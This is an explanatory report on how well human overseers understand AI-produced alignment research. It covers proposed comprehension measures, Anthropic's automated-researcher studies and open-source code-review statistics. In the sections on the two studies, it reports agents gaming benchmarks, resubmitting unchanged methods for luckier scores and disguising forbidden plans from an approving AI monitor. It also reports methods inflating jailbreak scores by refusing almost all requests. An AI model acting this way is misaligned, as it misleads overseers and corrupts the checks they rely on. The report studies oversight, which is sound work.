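# Measuring the comprehension gap between AI research output and its human overseers

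## What the comprehension gap is and what a measure must show

The comprehension gap is the difference between what AI-produced research contains and what the people responsible for that research understand of it. It can arise in any field, but it matters particularly in alignment research, which tries to make AI systems behave as their developers and users intend and to find out whether they do. Much of this work is experimental. Researchers write code, train models, design tests of the models' behaviour and deliberately attack the models to find weaknesses. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, lists deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safety training) among the failures that public benchmarks already measure. AI agents called automated alignment researchers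 can now do some of this research themselves. For *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues built agents that propose ideas, run experiments and refine their ideas to address the open problem of how to train a strong model when the only supervision comes from a weaker one.

An overseer is a person who must accept, reject or act on AI-produced research. The literature often uses "human oversight" more narrowly. In *Secure human oversight of AI* (2025), it usually refers to people who mitigate the risks of an AI system while it runs. An overseer of research instead judges a finished product, such as an experiment or a safety assessment. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), approval is mostly a formality unless reviewers have usable evidence, enough time to weigh it, and the power to intervene. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans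 Out of the Loop*, add that a human in the loop helps only if that human can independently see into it.

A reviewer can approve a correct result without understanding it. Suppose an agent reports that an extra training step lowers a model's rate of sycophantic answers from 30% to 10%. A reviewer reruns the code, gets the same figures, finds no bug and approves. But the reviewer hasn't noticed that the step works by making the model's answers much shorter, which leaves less room for flattery. If a colleague asks whether the step would still help a model that has to write long reports, the reviewer can only guess or ask the agent.

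Programmers already describe this experience. Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, interviewed 33 people after a programming experiment, and ten said they had checked the AI-generated code only superficially. One said, "tests pass, zap, done. That's a problem for my future self." Teams sometimes knowingly accept code before they can explain, modify and maintain it safely. *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026), a study of people who build software-engineering agents, calls such code "comprehension debt".

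How much a person needs to understand depends on what they have to do with that understanding. Oertel and colleagues judge comprehension relative to a task, and they cite a working definition of the shortfall as the difference between the understanding people have and the understanding their work requires. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026) likewise holds that whether understanding is adequate depends on who needs it, what they need to understand, and for what purpose. An overseer therefore need not follow every line. But *Judgment-Centred Software Engineering Education* (2026) points out that even one critical component that nobody understands may create a large debt.

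The purpose of comprehension in alignment research is to let people notice mistakes and, if necessary, take decisions back from AI systems. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) consider a plan in which AI agents produce the evidence that the next generation of agents is safe. They explain that later experiments expose earlier errors in most fields, but in alignment an overly optimistic safety assessment could lead a developer to deploy a misaligned system before anyone catches the error. Taking decisions back also requires people who can make them. *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (2026) warns that developers who no longer understand their systems may come to depend on AI for decisions they cannot independently evaluate. Some of the developers in *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* already hand bugs back to the agents because nobody can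 follow the code. Comprehension is only one part of the oversight that AI development needs, and the oversight gap is the shortfall in oversight as a whole.

### Too much to read, or too hard to follow

Two different causes can produce a comprehension gap: volume and difficulty. Some simple arithmetic helps to separate them. Let a team have H hours a week for reading, let its agents produce N results a week, and let one result take h hours to read in depth, which means closely enough to check the method, code or data. The largest share the team can read in depth is then

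H / (N × h).

With 50 hours available, 20 results and 5 hours needed per result, the share is one half. If the agents triple their output to 60 results, it falls to one sixth, although no single result has become harder. If output stays at 20 but each result now takes 15 hours, the share is also one sixth. The share alone therefore can't be used to tell whether the gap comes from volume or difficulty. Adding time can help distinguish them, because more hours or more readers will close a gap that comes from volume, but in the extreme case of difficulty no finite number of hours is enough.

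Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, argue that the volume of AI output threatens to overwhelm human oversight "long before" AI can produce work beyond expert understanding. They note that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report AI writing at least 75% of their new code, and they quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam saying that he barely looks at raw code any more. They also examine what Anthropic meant by "lead" when it said that its model Claude led 26% of the company's R&D work in August 2026. Under Anthropic's definition, a human supervises, corrects course and approves the outputs, but doing so does not strictly require understanding them.

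This is decent evidence that volume is already a problem. It is weaker evidence about whether volume or difficulty becomes a problem first, because Bodkin and colleagues do not estimate when difficulty would start to limit comprehension. The two causes may also reinforce each other. Selsam says that researchers are losing "the ability and the will" to take ownership of model-driven work. If people who stop reading also lose skill, h rises, and a gap first caused by volume becomes partly a gap caused by difficulty.

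*The Legibility Problem* (Carter, 2026), an essay by a computational biologist, has the opposite emphasis. Carter worries that AI systems will express their findings in concepts that do not map onto human ones. In chess, his main example, the best engines make moves that grandmasters cannot fully understand but trust because the engines are plainly stronger. He argues that science could go further, because a scientific intelligence could change the concepts people use to describe the world, while a chess engine cannot change how the pieces move. Such changes took generations in the past, but AI might compress them into years or months.

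Chess is an imperfect guide to alignment. Every chess game ends in a result, so players can trust an engine's record without understanding its moves. Bowkis and colleagues stress that nobody can directly measure the alignment of a sufficiently advanced system, and that researchers have to infer it from indirect tests. If AI systems do produce alignment arguments that humans cannot follow, humans will have less independent evidence to rely on than chess players do. But Carter bases his case on chess and the history of science, not on AI findings that experts have failed to understand, and he also fears that discoveries will be lost among more output than any institution can parse. For current work, the claim that volume is the problem looks better supported than the claim that experts cannot understand the findings, but a measure should still be able to show when that changes.

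Bowkis and colleagues list both causes, and they also describe a difficulty that can arise without alien concepts. They distinguish crisp tasks, which have clear criteria of success, from fuzzy ones, on which reasonable experts may disagree. Deciding what a set of experiments implies about a model's safety is fuzzy. They imagine ten papers that each give evidence that a new model is not scheming (covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective). If all ten rest on the same theory of how models behave, they may provide much less support than ten independent papers would. An overseer could read all ten in depth, follow each argument and still be far too confident. Testing comprehension one result at a time would not detect this overconfidence.

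### What understanding could consist of

In *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (2026), Heidari and Mohseni, a machine-learning researcher and a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, give a definition of understanding that one can try to test. They would let researchers delegate a task to AI only if the scientific community can still explain, defend and contest the resulting claims, and keeps the skills to do so. They divide this understanding into three abilities. *Comprehension*, in their narrower sense, is the ability to explain a result's claims, assumptions, methods and limitations. *Critical assessment* is the ability to challenge a claim and reject it if necessary. *Capability retention* is the community's ability to keep using the relevant skills without depending wholly on a particular AI system. They separately require that accountable humans judge which questions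 matter and what findings mean.

Their clearest example comes from mathematics. In October 2026 OpenAI released a large set of new results from an internal model, many with computer-checkable proofs. A mathematician can go through such a proof line by line and learn that the theorem holds without learning why. Heidari and Mohseni call such a result verified but not yet understood. The reviewer of the sycophancy experiment is in the same position, but with weaker verification.

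Heidari and Mohseni give two arguments that reliability is not enough to justify depending on AI research that people do not understand. The first is that when people depend on a human expert whose work they do not understand, the expert at least understands it and can be questioned about it. The second is that accuracy in familiar domains does not guarantee accuracy in new ones or show that an AI system pursues human ends, and that confirming either requires a check that does not rely wholly on the system itself. This is the stronger argument for alignment, because the trustworthiness of AI systems is in question.

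Heidari and Mohseni's test sets no pass mark, and it applies to a community, so different people may understand different parts of the work as long as together they can check and contest all of it. For measurement, it suggests testing whether people can answer for the work without the AI, as examiners and hiring panels already do. Heidari and Mohseni prefer this approach because nobody can see whether a researcher formed an interpretation before or after consulting an AI.

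Four candidate measures could help assess these abilities. The share of output that people read in depth shows whether anyone has had the chance to understand it. Planted errors, which are known flaws inserted into a piece of work, show how many flaws reviewers catch and how well calibrated they are, meaning how closely their stated confidence matches how often they are right. Independent reproduction means obtaining a result again from its description, without the original code or help from the AI that produced it, and the time this takes a person shows whether people still have the necessary skills. In an unaided test, people explain or extend the work without AI assistance. This matters because a plausible AI explanation does not necessarily produce lasting understanding, a concern that *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* takes from its practitioner sources.

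### What a good measure needs

The first requirement is validity, which means that a score should change with understanding and with little else. Understanding is hard to observe, so a proxy measure substitutes something easy to count. Many proxies fail this requirement. *Judgment-Centred Software Engineering Education* calls frequency of AI use a poor proxy because a person can delegate heavily and still verify everything with care. Bodkin and colleagues are equally cautious about their own proxies, such as the number of comments human reviewers leave on code. They write that stable numbers do not show good comprehension and that changing numbers do not prove bad comprehension.

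The experiment by Oertel and colleagues shows one way to check validity. Each of 35 participants wrote one small Java program alone, produced another with an AI chat tool, and only read the task description for a third. The experimenters then planted four or five errors in each program and asked the participants to find them. They found 88.5% in their own code, 80% in the code they had produced with AI and 66.9% in the code they had never seen. The share of markings that were wrong rose from about 2% in self-written code to nearly 13% in unseen code. This is the order one would expect if finding errors tracks understanding. Self-ratings were less sensitive. Higher ratings went with faster error-finding, but 18 of 33 participants gave their own code and the AI-assisted code the same rating. Each program was only a single method, so the experiment supports the technique more than it supports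 any particular number for research.

A measure must also be reliable, meaning that two competent assessors give much the same score. This will be harder for fuzzy research judgements than for planted bugs. Bodkin and colleagues propose oral examinations and set a target of 90% agreement between auditors who grade them separately. No pilot has yet tested this target.

People can also game a measure, by cramming before an examination or leaving empty comments to push up a count. Oertel and colleagues did not mention the comprehension test until the programming was over, so that nobody would study the code unusually hard, and they varied the number of planted errors so that nobody could stop at an expected total. A company that tests the same staff every quarter cannot keep such details secret for long.

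Expert time limits all of this, because testing comprehension takes hours that experts also need for reading. Bodkin and colleagues estimate a pilot of about 22 oral examinations at roughly 1,000 hours of auditors' time, or some 45 hours each. At that rate, a laboratory could test a sample of its research, but nowhere near all of it.

Even a valid, reliable and easy-to-obtain score means little without a baseline from human-made research, because reviewers have never understood all human work either. Heidari and Mohseni acknowledge that few physicists can derive the results their instruments rely on, and Carter notes that doctors have prescribed the diabetes drug metformin for decades without a full account of how it works. A finding that overseers understand 40% of AI-produced results would be alarming if they understood 80% of the results in comparable human papers, but unremarkable if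 they understood 45%.

The choice of baseline can reverse the conclusion. In the Java experiment, participants found 8.5 percentage points fewer errors in AI-assisted code than in their own, but 13.1 points more than in unseen code. An overseer who receives a finished result from an automated alignment researcher is more like a reader of unseen code. The fair comparison for that overseer would be unseen human work of similar difficulty, which the experiment lacks because an AI model wrote the unseen solutions for two of the three tasks. Bodkin and colleagues' study of code review uses the first quarter of 2024 as its baseline, when their methods detected no AI-written contributions. That baseline captures human habits before AI agents, though software projects may have changed in other ways since.

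A reviewer who half understands a colleague's paper can ask the colleague, but with AI-produced research there may be no such person. Heidari and Mohseni argue that when earlier scientists gave up a task, the understanding usually passed to other people, such as specialists, toolmakers and teachers. A baseline that measures only reviewers' understanding leaves out this further advantage of human research, and will make the two cases seem more alike than they are.

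## Anthropic's automated alignment researchers: results scored by benchmark

Two Anthropic studies are good examples of the research overseers would have to understand. In both, AI agents devised and tested their own training methods, which were ranked by score.

### April 2026: learning from a weaker teacher

The first is the weak-to-strong study by Wen and colleagues, which Anthropic summarised in *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026). It concerns how people could supervise an AI system more capable than they are. The researchers used a small model, Qwen 1.5-0.5B-Chat, as a stand-in for the people. It teaches a larger model, Qwen 3-4B-Base, by showing it answers that the small model rates as good. Many of these answers are wrong, and the aim is for the larger model to end up better than its teacher.

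The score is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

The ceiling is how well the larger model performs after training on correct answers. The PGR is 0.75 if the teacher gets 60% of questions right, the student gets 75%, and the ceiling is 80%.

Two of Anthropic's researchers spent seven days tuning four promising methods from earlier work and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days and reached 0.97, at a cost of about $18,000. Each copy had a sandbox for running code, a forum for sharing findings, and a server that returned the PGR of each submitted method. The agents used 800 hours in total, while two people working seven eight-hour days would use 112. The scores therefore compare what each group achieved with its total resources, not skill per hour.

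The methods scored lower on other tasks. The best one scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, which was still about twice the human baseline. The second-best scored 0.75 on mathematics but made coding worse. When Anthropic tried the best method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system, it found no statistically significant improvement. Anthropic suggests that this may reflect the limits of an early trial, which tested one idea with a simple scoring method, but it also says that the agents tend to exploit features peculiar to the models and datasets they are given. The PGR of 0.97 gave no way to predict this result, though someone who understood why the method worked on the two Qwen models might have predicted it.

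Some agents also cheated. On the mathematics tasks, one noticed that the most common answer to each problem was usually correct, so it told the student to pick that answer and ignore the teacher. On a task where the student had to predict whether a piece of code was right, another ran the code against some tests to get the answer. The researchers caught and disqualified these entries. Picking the most common answer is a sensible way to solve mathematics problems, so a reviewer would recognize it as cheating only if they knew that the study was about learning from a weak teacher.

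Anthropic says its researchers can still interpret what the agents did and why, but this is the researchers' own judgement. Anthropic's summary describes no test in which somebody explained a winning method or rebuilt it from its description. Anthropic also warns that the ideas could later become much harder to verify, which it calls "alien science", and it wants people to inspect both the results and the methods of any automated researchers.

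### August 2026: ten alignment failures

Chen and colleagues gave their agents a broader task, which was to train bad behaviour out of small open models with roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters. For each of ten alignment failures, the work went as follows:

1. Four Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents search the literature and write a shared survey of earlier methods, with a short recipe for each.
2. Five automated alignment researchers, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, begin work in parallel. Each reads the survey, a briefing on the failure and a leaderboard of the methods tried so far, searches the web again and chooses an idea.
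3. The agent writes a "mini-paper" that explains the method and the reasoning behind it before any result exists. AI monitors check that the code matches the paper and obeys the rules, which forbid training on benchmark data or copying the behaviour of a stronger model.
4. The agent's program trains the target model for about 30 minutes on one GPU.
5. A separate evaluator scores the trained model on three to five safety benchmarks and checks that its general abilities have not collapsed.
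6. The result goes onto the leaderboard, and the agent begins its next attempt in a fresh session, with a file of notes on what it has already tried.

A run lasts for up to 48 hours, or until the scores stop improving. The score on each benchmark is the share of the distance between the untrained model and a perfect result that the method closes:

headroom closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

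A model that answers honestly 60% of the time before training and 90% afterwards has closed 75% of the headroom. The overall score is the geometric mean across the benchmarks, which gives a lower score to methods with uneven gains. A method that closes 80%, 80% and 5% of the headroom on three benchmarks averages 55%, but its geometric mean is about 32%. If a method fails to improve any one of the benchmarks, its overall score is zero.

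| Alignment failure | Behaviour tested | Headroom closed by the winning method |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploiting a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants | 96% |
| Deception | Stating under pressure what the model otherwise treats as false | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeying instructions hidden in the data it is processing | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complying with a harmful request in an adversarial disguise | 67% |
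| Social bias | Letting a person's demographic group shape what it writes | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Revealing or using personal information where it should not | 57% |
| Power seeking | Taking covert or harmful actions for a needless advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Making claims that its source does not support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answering confidently when it does not know | 39% |
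| Sycophancy | Giving way to a user's stated belief | 26% |

A method could score well by exploiting quirks of the benchmarks, so Chen and colleagues also tested whether the methods generalised beyond what the agents had optimised for. They kept one benchmark per failure hidden from the agents, and the top method from the leaderboard beat the untrained model on all ten. The gains also held when they applied selected methods to models between 1.8 and 4.7 times larger. They also used Petri, an auditing tool in which an AI model invents scenarios to provoke the bad behaviour and rates the responses. The trained models did better than the untrained ones for almost every failure and length of conversation. Petri gives the cleanest evidence of the three tests because nobody used its ratings to choose the methods.

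In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to fix an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. It closed 65% of the safety gap in about 60 hours, compared with 72% for the released model. But Sonnet 5 was optimising the Petri rating in this experiment, so Petri was no longer an independent test.

A higher benchmark score did not always mean a better audit result. Petri rates behaviour from 1 to 10, and lower is safer. For deception, the untrained model scored 7.5, a method from the middle of the leaderboard scored 5.4 and the winning method scored 5.7. The difference between the two methods is well within the margin of error. Chen and colleagues audited only four methods for each of two failures, too few to establish whether the safety benefit levels off as benchmark scores rise. But an overseer who saw only the leaderboard would have thought the winner clearly safer than the method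 in the middle.

Passing the check on general ability can also mislead. All ten winning methods made the target model worse at following instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 percentage points. They still passed because the check has so few test questions that it only catches drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. Chen and colleagues report this, and say that the check rules out a collapse but doesn't show that ability is unchanged.

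Chen and colleagues also compared the agents with people. They recruited 28 researchers, with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, who submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures and had up to eight hours to work on each idea. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. But the researchers never saw a score and could not revise their ideas, while the agents could learn from roughly 150 scored attempts. The best of 150 noisy scores is also likely to be inflated by luck. Chen and colleagues therefore do not treat this as a direct comparison, and they add that researchers at the leading laboratories might have done better.

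In a separate experiment, 30 runs that started from a human idea ended with scores similar to those of 30 runs that did not. So the agents may not need people to supply ideas, although people may still need to understand the agents' ideas. The number of these ideas will probably keep growing, since an agent costs about $4 an hour to run, compared with the $150 that Chen and colleagues paid their human researchers.

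### What people checked and what they left to a score

In the April study, people chose the task and how to score it, excluded results obtained by cheating, and looked at the agents' ideas closely enough to say they could interpret them. PGR determined which methods won. In the August study, AI models did much more of the checking.

| Question in the August study | Who or what answered it |
|---|---|
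| Does this benchmark really test the failure? | People, who read about 25 examples and 25 model responses from each candidate |
| Does the method obey the rules? | A Claude Opus 4.8 monitor that read the code |
| Does the mini-paper describe the code accurately? | A second AI monitor |
| Did the method reduce the failure? | The benchmark scores |
| Does the model behave better in new scenarios? | Petri, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as both auditor and judge |
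| Did an agent cheat? | An AI monitor, with Claude Opus 4.8 reviewing each flagged case |
| Is a human researcher's idea technically sound? | A second human expert |

A human expert reviewed every idea that a person submitted, but the study has no such step for the agents' ideas. People did much of their reading on the benchmarks instead. Each failure had four to six benchmarks, including the hidden one, so if people applied the protocol to each benchmark separately, they read some 2,000 to 3,000 examples and responses.

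Neither Anthropic's summary of the April study nor the main text of the August paper reports how long people spent reading, reproducing or explaining the winning methods. The August paper also doesn't say how many of the agents' 1,601 mini-papers anybody read. The two studies show how much the agents can produce, but without these figures they can't be used to calculate a comprehension gap.

The mini-papers were meant to make such reading possible. Chen and colleagues say that the agents produce far more methods than a person could inspect by rerunning them, so each method needs documentation that a person can understand and build on. Reading all the mini-papers at one hour each would take 1,601 hours, or 40 working weeks. This overstates the work, because many of the methods were closely related. On sycophancy, for example, 98% used the same basic approach. One person could read the ten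 winners in depth, at five hours each, in little more than a week, so the volume of AI output would be a poor excuse for not understanding the methods a laboratory means to use.

Two parts of the paper help explain why a winning method works. One compares the best human and AI ideas for reducing deception. Both methods train the model to give the same answer under pressure as it gives without pressure. The AI method adds pairs of examples that differ only in whether the statement they contain is true, so that the model learns to correct falsehoods without contradicting everything it is told.

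The other is an experiment on sycophancy, in which Chen and colleagues repeated the search with some techniques forbidden. Agents that could only fine-tune the model on example answers, using data of their own choosing, closed 4.5% of the headroom. They closed 18.7% when they could also train the model to match the output probabilities of a copy of itself, and 26.4% with no restrictions. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from the training objective rather than the data, at least for this one failure in one small model. An overseer who knew these results could answer some in-depth questions about the methods, but Chen and colleagues did not test whether anyone can.

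### Does anyone need to understand a method that scores well?

Chen and colleagues give a reason not to worry too much about this. Bowkis and colleagues, of the UK AI Security Institute, argue that automated research is dangerous on tasks where flawed human judgement lets errors through, but in the August study "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human, decides whether a fix works".

This argument has considerable merit because the research produces a trained model whose behavior people can test directly. The model would behave the same way even if an agent's mini-paper gave the wrong explanation for a method's success. A tired or overconfident reviewer can't approve a method that doesn't work, because the reviewer's opinion doesn't affect the score.

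The argument works best for results that are verified but not yet understood, like some of those in OpenAI's mathematics release. On 6 October 2026 the company published 722 manuscripts, many with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Quartz (2026) reports that the ten results OpenAI released in August all had complete Lean proofs. For the October release, *OpenAI et les maths* (Actu Alt Plus, 2026) counts 162 of the 722 manuscripts as verified in Lean, while *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (Techno-Science, 2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have a formal version. The two figures need not conflict, since several manuscripts can belong to one result. Neither article gives the number of manuscripts that mathematicians have read. By 7 October OpenAI had withdrawn three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others. OpenAI seems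 to regard understanding as a separate job, since it plans to fund workshops on understanding the major results (*OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, Free Press Journal).

A safety benchmark provides much weaker assurance than a Lean proof, which establishes that a theorem holds in every case it covers. The benchmarks in the August study contain about 200 test examples on average, and people have to infer from those how the model will behave in other situations. So someone has to understand why doing well on the examples is a sign of alignment.

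Chen and colleagues' own experiments show how easily that link can fail. When they scored a team of agents on a single prompt-injection benchmark, the winning method closed 70.9% of the headroom. On two other benchmarks for the same failure, it closed only 2.0% on one and made the model worse on the other (−11.9%). In a similar experiment on jailbreaks, some methods raised their scores by making the model refuse almost everything. One trained model answered only 6% of harmless requests. Chen and colleagues caught these methods with a check for excessive refusal, which they could only have known to add because they understood what a jailbreak benchmark doesn't measure.

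This reply shows that people must understand the tests, but not that they must understand all 1,601 methods or even all ten winners. If a developer only wants to know whether a small model now resists the kinds of jailbreak in the benchmarks, a good set of tests may well be enough. But developers will want to use these methods on new models and in new situations, where the existing scores are a less certain guide, as in the disappointing trial on Claude Sonnet 4. Chen and colleagues also point out that some failures have no benchmark, because they are new or because they were too minor in weaker models for anyone to build one. In such cases people would need some idea of why a method works to judge whether it will work again.

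Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* distinguishes between evaluating an output and evaluating the process that produced it. To find out whether a string theory textbook is accurate, a physicist might read it and try to follow its claims, while someone else might consider the reputation of the professors who wrote it and the quality of the peer review. Most real evaluations mix the two, and evaluating the process becomes more important when the output is difficult to evaluate. A benchmark evaluates an output, the trained model, without anyone having to follow the reasoning behind it.

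Carlsmith also separates "number-go-up" research, where the main question is whether a clear metric improved, from normal science, where people have to judge whether an experiment was well designed and how to interpret it. He thinks number-go-up research is easier to evaluate. Both Anthropic studies turn an alignment problem into number-go-up research, though deciding whether the metric is the right one is still a matter of normal science. Anthropic acknowledges that most alignment problems are not nearly as neat.

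Overseers might instead evaluate the process, and the August study has some evidence about how its agents behave. Its monitors found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of these the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score, and in eight it had tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the monitor that approves proposals. None of the cheating attempts became a reported winner. That is fairly reassuring about these agents, but Carlsmith points out that a code review can catch an employee's honest mistakes and still miss bugs hidden on purpose. Chen and colleagues say that their agents were not trying hard to evade detection. The monitor that confirmed the cheating was also the same model as the agents, Claude Opus 4.8, so it may have shared their blind spots.

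Evaluating the process does not remove the need for understanding either. Carlsmith describes it as a problem of generalisation, in which people study how an AI system behaves on tasks where they can judge its output well, and use this to predict its behaviour on tasks where they can't. This requires that there still be some tasks where they can judge the output.

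## How much AI output people read: code review in open-source AI projects

People can't judge work that they haven't looked at, so the simplest measure of comprehension is the share of AI output that they read in depth:

share read in depth = results that a responsible person studied closely / results that the organisation accepted

It is hard to count how much AI output people have reviewed because "reviewed" can mean several things. A reviewer may have opened a result, skimmed its summary, read it alongside the code and data, or checked it by rerunning the experiment. In the earlier example, a training step cut a model's sycophantic answers from 30% to 10% by making all its answers shorter. A reviewer who skimmed that report would learn the two percentages, but would have to read some of the model's answers to have a chance of noticing how short they were.

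Rerunning should rank above reading only when the same person has done both, since the reviewer in that example reran the code and still missed the explanation. Rerunning also no longer needs a person, so a record of a successful rerun is not evidence that a person read anything. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes CORE-Bench, which tests whether an AI system can reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had saturated the test fifteen months later.

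A laboratory could report how many results received each level of review. Suppose it accepted 100 results in a month, and its staff opened 95 of them, skimmed 60, read 15 with the code and data, and reran 5 of those 15. It could truthfully claim that people reviewed 95% of the work, although they read only 15% in depth.

### Five kinds of proxy

Since nobody can watch a whole research staff read, measures of reading have to rely on the traces it leaves. Bodkin and colleagues propose five categories of proxy measure:

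- *Specification:* how concretely people tell agents what to do, and whether they keep those instructions up to date.
- *Interaction depth:* how much people probe, question and redirect the agents.
- *Inspection:* how often people look at the agents' output, and for how long.
- *Documentation:* how complete and accurate the documents are, and how much people revise them.
- *Review:* how often and how quickly people review the agents' code, and how many comments they leave.

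Inspection is the closest measure of the share of AI output that people read in depth, though a file can be open without anyone reading it. Interaction depth is more ambiguous, because a researcher who keeps sending an agent back to work may have found a mistake in the method or may just dislike the score. Documentation is also an unreliable measure, because an agent can write an excellent manual that nobody reads. This is presumably why the proposal also counts human revisions.

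The first four categories require transcripts of staff working with their agents, and only the laboratories have those. Nobody has yet piloted most of these proxy measures. Bodkin and colleagues suggest validating them against their proposed oral examinations, to see whether low scores predict poor understanding.

Code review is the only category that outsiders can already study. Bodkin and colleagues cite one earlier study in which reviewers said their main difficulty was understanding the change, and another in which participation in code review predicted how many defects were found after release.

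### Code review from 2024 to 2026

On GitHub, a site where programmers share code, a contributor proposes a change as a pull request, which the project merges if it accepts the change. Bodkin and colleagues collected pull requests from 2,135 repositories, each holding one project's code, across 224 organisations. They included all 1,278 public repositories of 179 AI developers and 857 AI repositories from 45 broader organisations. They compared the first quarter of 2024 with the nine months from October 2025 to June 2026. The number of merged pull requests rose from about 54,000 in the first quarter of 2024 to 162,000 in the second quarter of 2026, partly because more repositories were active. Every pull request had eight weeks to attract reviews, so older ones had no advantage.

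Individual contributors also submitted much more code. Among 337 regular contributors, the median amount submitted per quarter rose from 6,260 lines to 17,720, a factor of 2.83 (95% interval 2.10 to 3.64). The factor was 3.02 (2.47 to 4.36) for the 202 people with detected AI use and 2.32 for the other 135. Stricter and looser definitions of a regular contributor gave overall factors between 2.72 and 2.93.

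To see whether review kept up, Bodkin and colleagues sorted merged pull requests into three groups: those with a mark of AI use, such as a coding tool's signature, those without one, and those from 42 high-volume accounts, each of which had merged at least 300 pull requests in one of the quarters. Volume alone defines the last group, so it may include code written without AI. A pull request counted as reviewed if at least one person other than its author left a formal review. The comment rate covers only reviewed pull requests and includes only comments people attached to particular lines of code.

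| Measure | Group | January–March 2024 | June 2026 (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share with a human review | No AI mark | 77–78% | 78.8% (78.3–79.2) |
| | AI-marked | None detected | 71.2% (70.3–72.1) |
| | High-volume accounts | 44–55% | 19.8% (18.9–20.7) |
| Human comments per 1,000 lines | No AI mark | 3.96 | 1.82 (1.74–1.90) |
| | AI-marked | None detected | 1.44 (1.32–1.57) |
| | High-volume accounts | 1.4–2.2 | 0.80 (0.65–0.99) |

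The human review rate for unmarked pull requests hardly changed, but the rate across all three groups fell from about 76% of merged pull requests in early 2024 to about 68% in June 2026. The mix of the three groups had changed. For instance, high-volume accounts' share of merged pull requests rose from 4.7% to 15.2% by the second quarter of 2026.

Even the steady 78% is weak evidence that people read the code. Outside the high-volume accounts, only 20–26% of merged pull requests received any comment on a line of code. Some reviewers who approved without such a comment will have read carefully and found nothing wrong, but others may have only glanced at the title, and the data don't show which. For high-volume accounts, only 3–7% of pull requests received a line comment.

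### Did reviewers really pay less attention?

The gap of about eight percentage points between marked and unmarked pull requests depends on how one takes the average, so it may not be evidence that people accept AI-written code without checking it. The rates in the table count every pull request equally, which gives most weight to the busiest projects. Suppose one project has 50 core contributors and reviews 80 of its 100 AI-marked changes, while another has 10 core contributors and reviews 180 of its 300. Counting every change equally, the review rate is 260 out of 400, or 65%. Weighting each project by its number of core contributors gives about 77%.

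When Bodkin and colleagues weighted their data by contributors, the gap disappeared, with June 2026 review rates of 78.1% for AI-marked pull requests and 78.2% for the rest. This suggests that the gap arises mostly because projects with many AI-marked changes review less, rather than because reviewers within a project are laxer about AI. The unweighted figure is still the relevant measure of how much AI-written code was merged without review. In June 2026, that was 29% of AI-marked pull requests.

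Most of the fall to 20% in the review rate for high-volume accounts seems to come from projects that joined the data later. In the 332 repositories that were active in every quarter, people reviewed 43.6% of these accounts' pull requests in June 2026, compared with 44–55% in early 2024, though the rate varied considerably in between.

The AI marks also miss a lot of AI use. Bodkin and colleagues detected it in about 17% of pull requests in the second quarter of 2026 and treat this as a minimum. Some tools leave no trace by default, and some ways of merging code erase the traces. So the unmarked group must contain plenty of AI-written code, which would make the two groups look more alike than they are. It may also help explain why comments on unmarked code have fallen nearly as far as comments on marked code. The comparison between 2024 and 2026 is more reliable because it doesn't depend on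 the marks, although some programmers were already using chatbots and AI autocompletion in early 2024.

The fall in comments per thousand lines needs the most careful interpretation because longer pull requests explain more than half of it. The monthly totals imply that the average reviewed pull request without an AI mark grew from about 366 lines in early 2024 to 603 in June 2026. Comments per pull request fell from about 1.45 to 1.10, but even if they had stayed at 1.45, the rate would have dropped from 3.96 to 2.40 per thousand lines. The rest of the decline came from reviewers writing about a quarter fewer comments on each pull request, even though each one gave them more to comment on.

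The difference between AI-marked and unmarked code also disappears when comments are counted per pull request. In June 2026, people wrote an average of about 1.1 comments per reviewed pull request of either kind, although the AI-marked ones were longer, averaging about 772 lines.

Even if comments per line fell because changes got longer, volume may still be the problem, since a reviewer who gives 600 lines the effort that used to go into 370 pays less attention to each line. Outside the high-volume accounts, people wrote about twice as many comments in the second quarter of 2026 as in the first quarter of 2024, but on more than four times as many lines. The later data include more projects, but comments per line also fell by about half in the 332 repositories that were active throughout.

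Comments might fall for more benign reasons. The code may have become cleaner, or an AI reviewer may have caught the obvious errors first. The counts exclude comments from known AI reviewers. They also give a remark about spelling the same weight as one about a false assumption. The dataset is therefore good evidence that human review per line of code has decreased, but much weaker evidence about what reviewers understood.

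The comprehension gap at frontier laboratories could be smaller or larger than in these projects. Their staff may learn how code works in ways that leave no comments, such as by talking to the person who directed the work. But the volume of code seems to be growing even faster there. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. This is only roughly comparable to the open-source study's factor of 2.83, because the baselines differ. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, uses Anthropic's figure but warns that eight times the code doesn't mean eight times the research, because coding is only part of a researcher's job.

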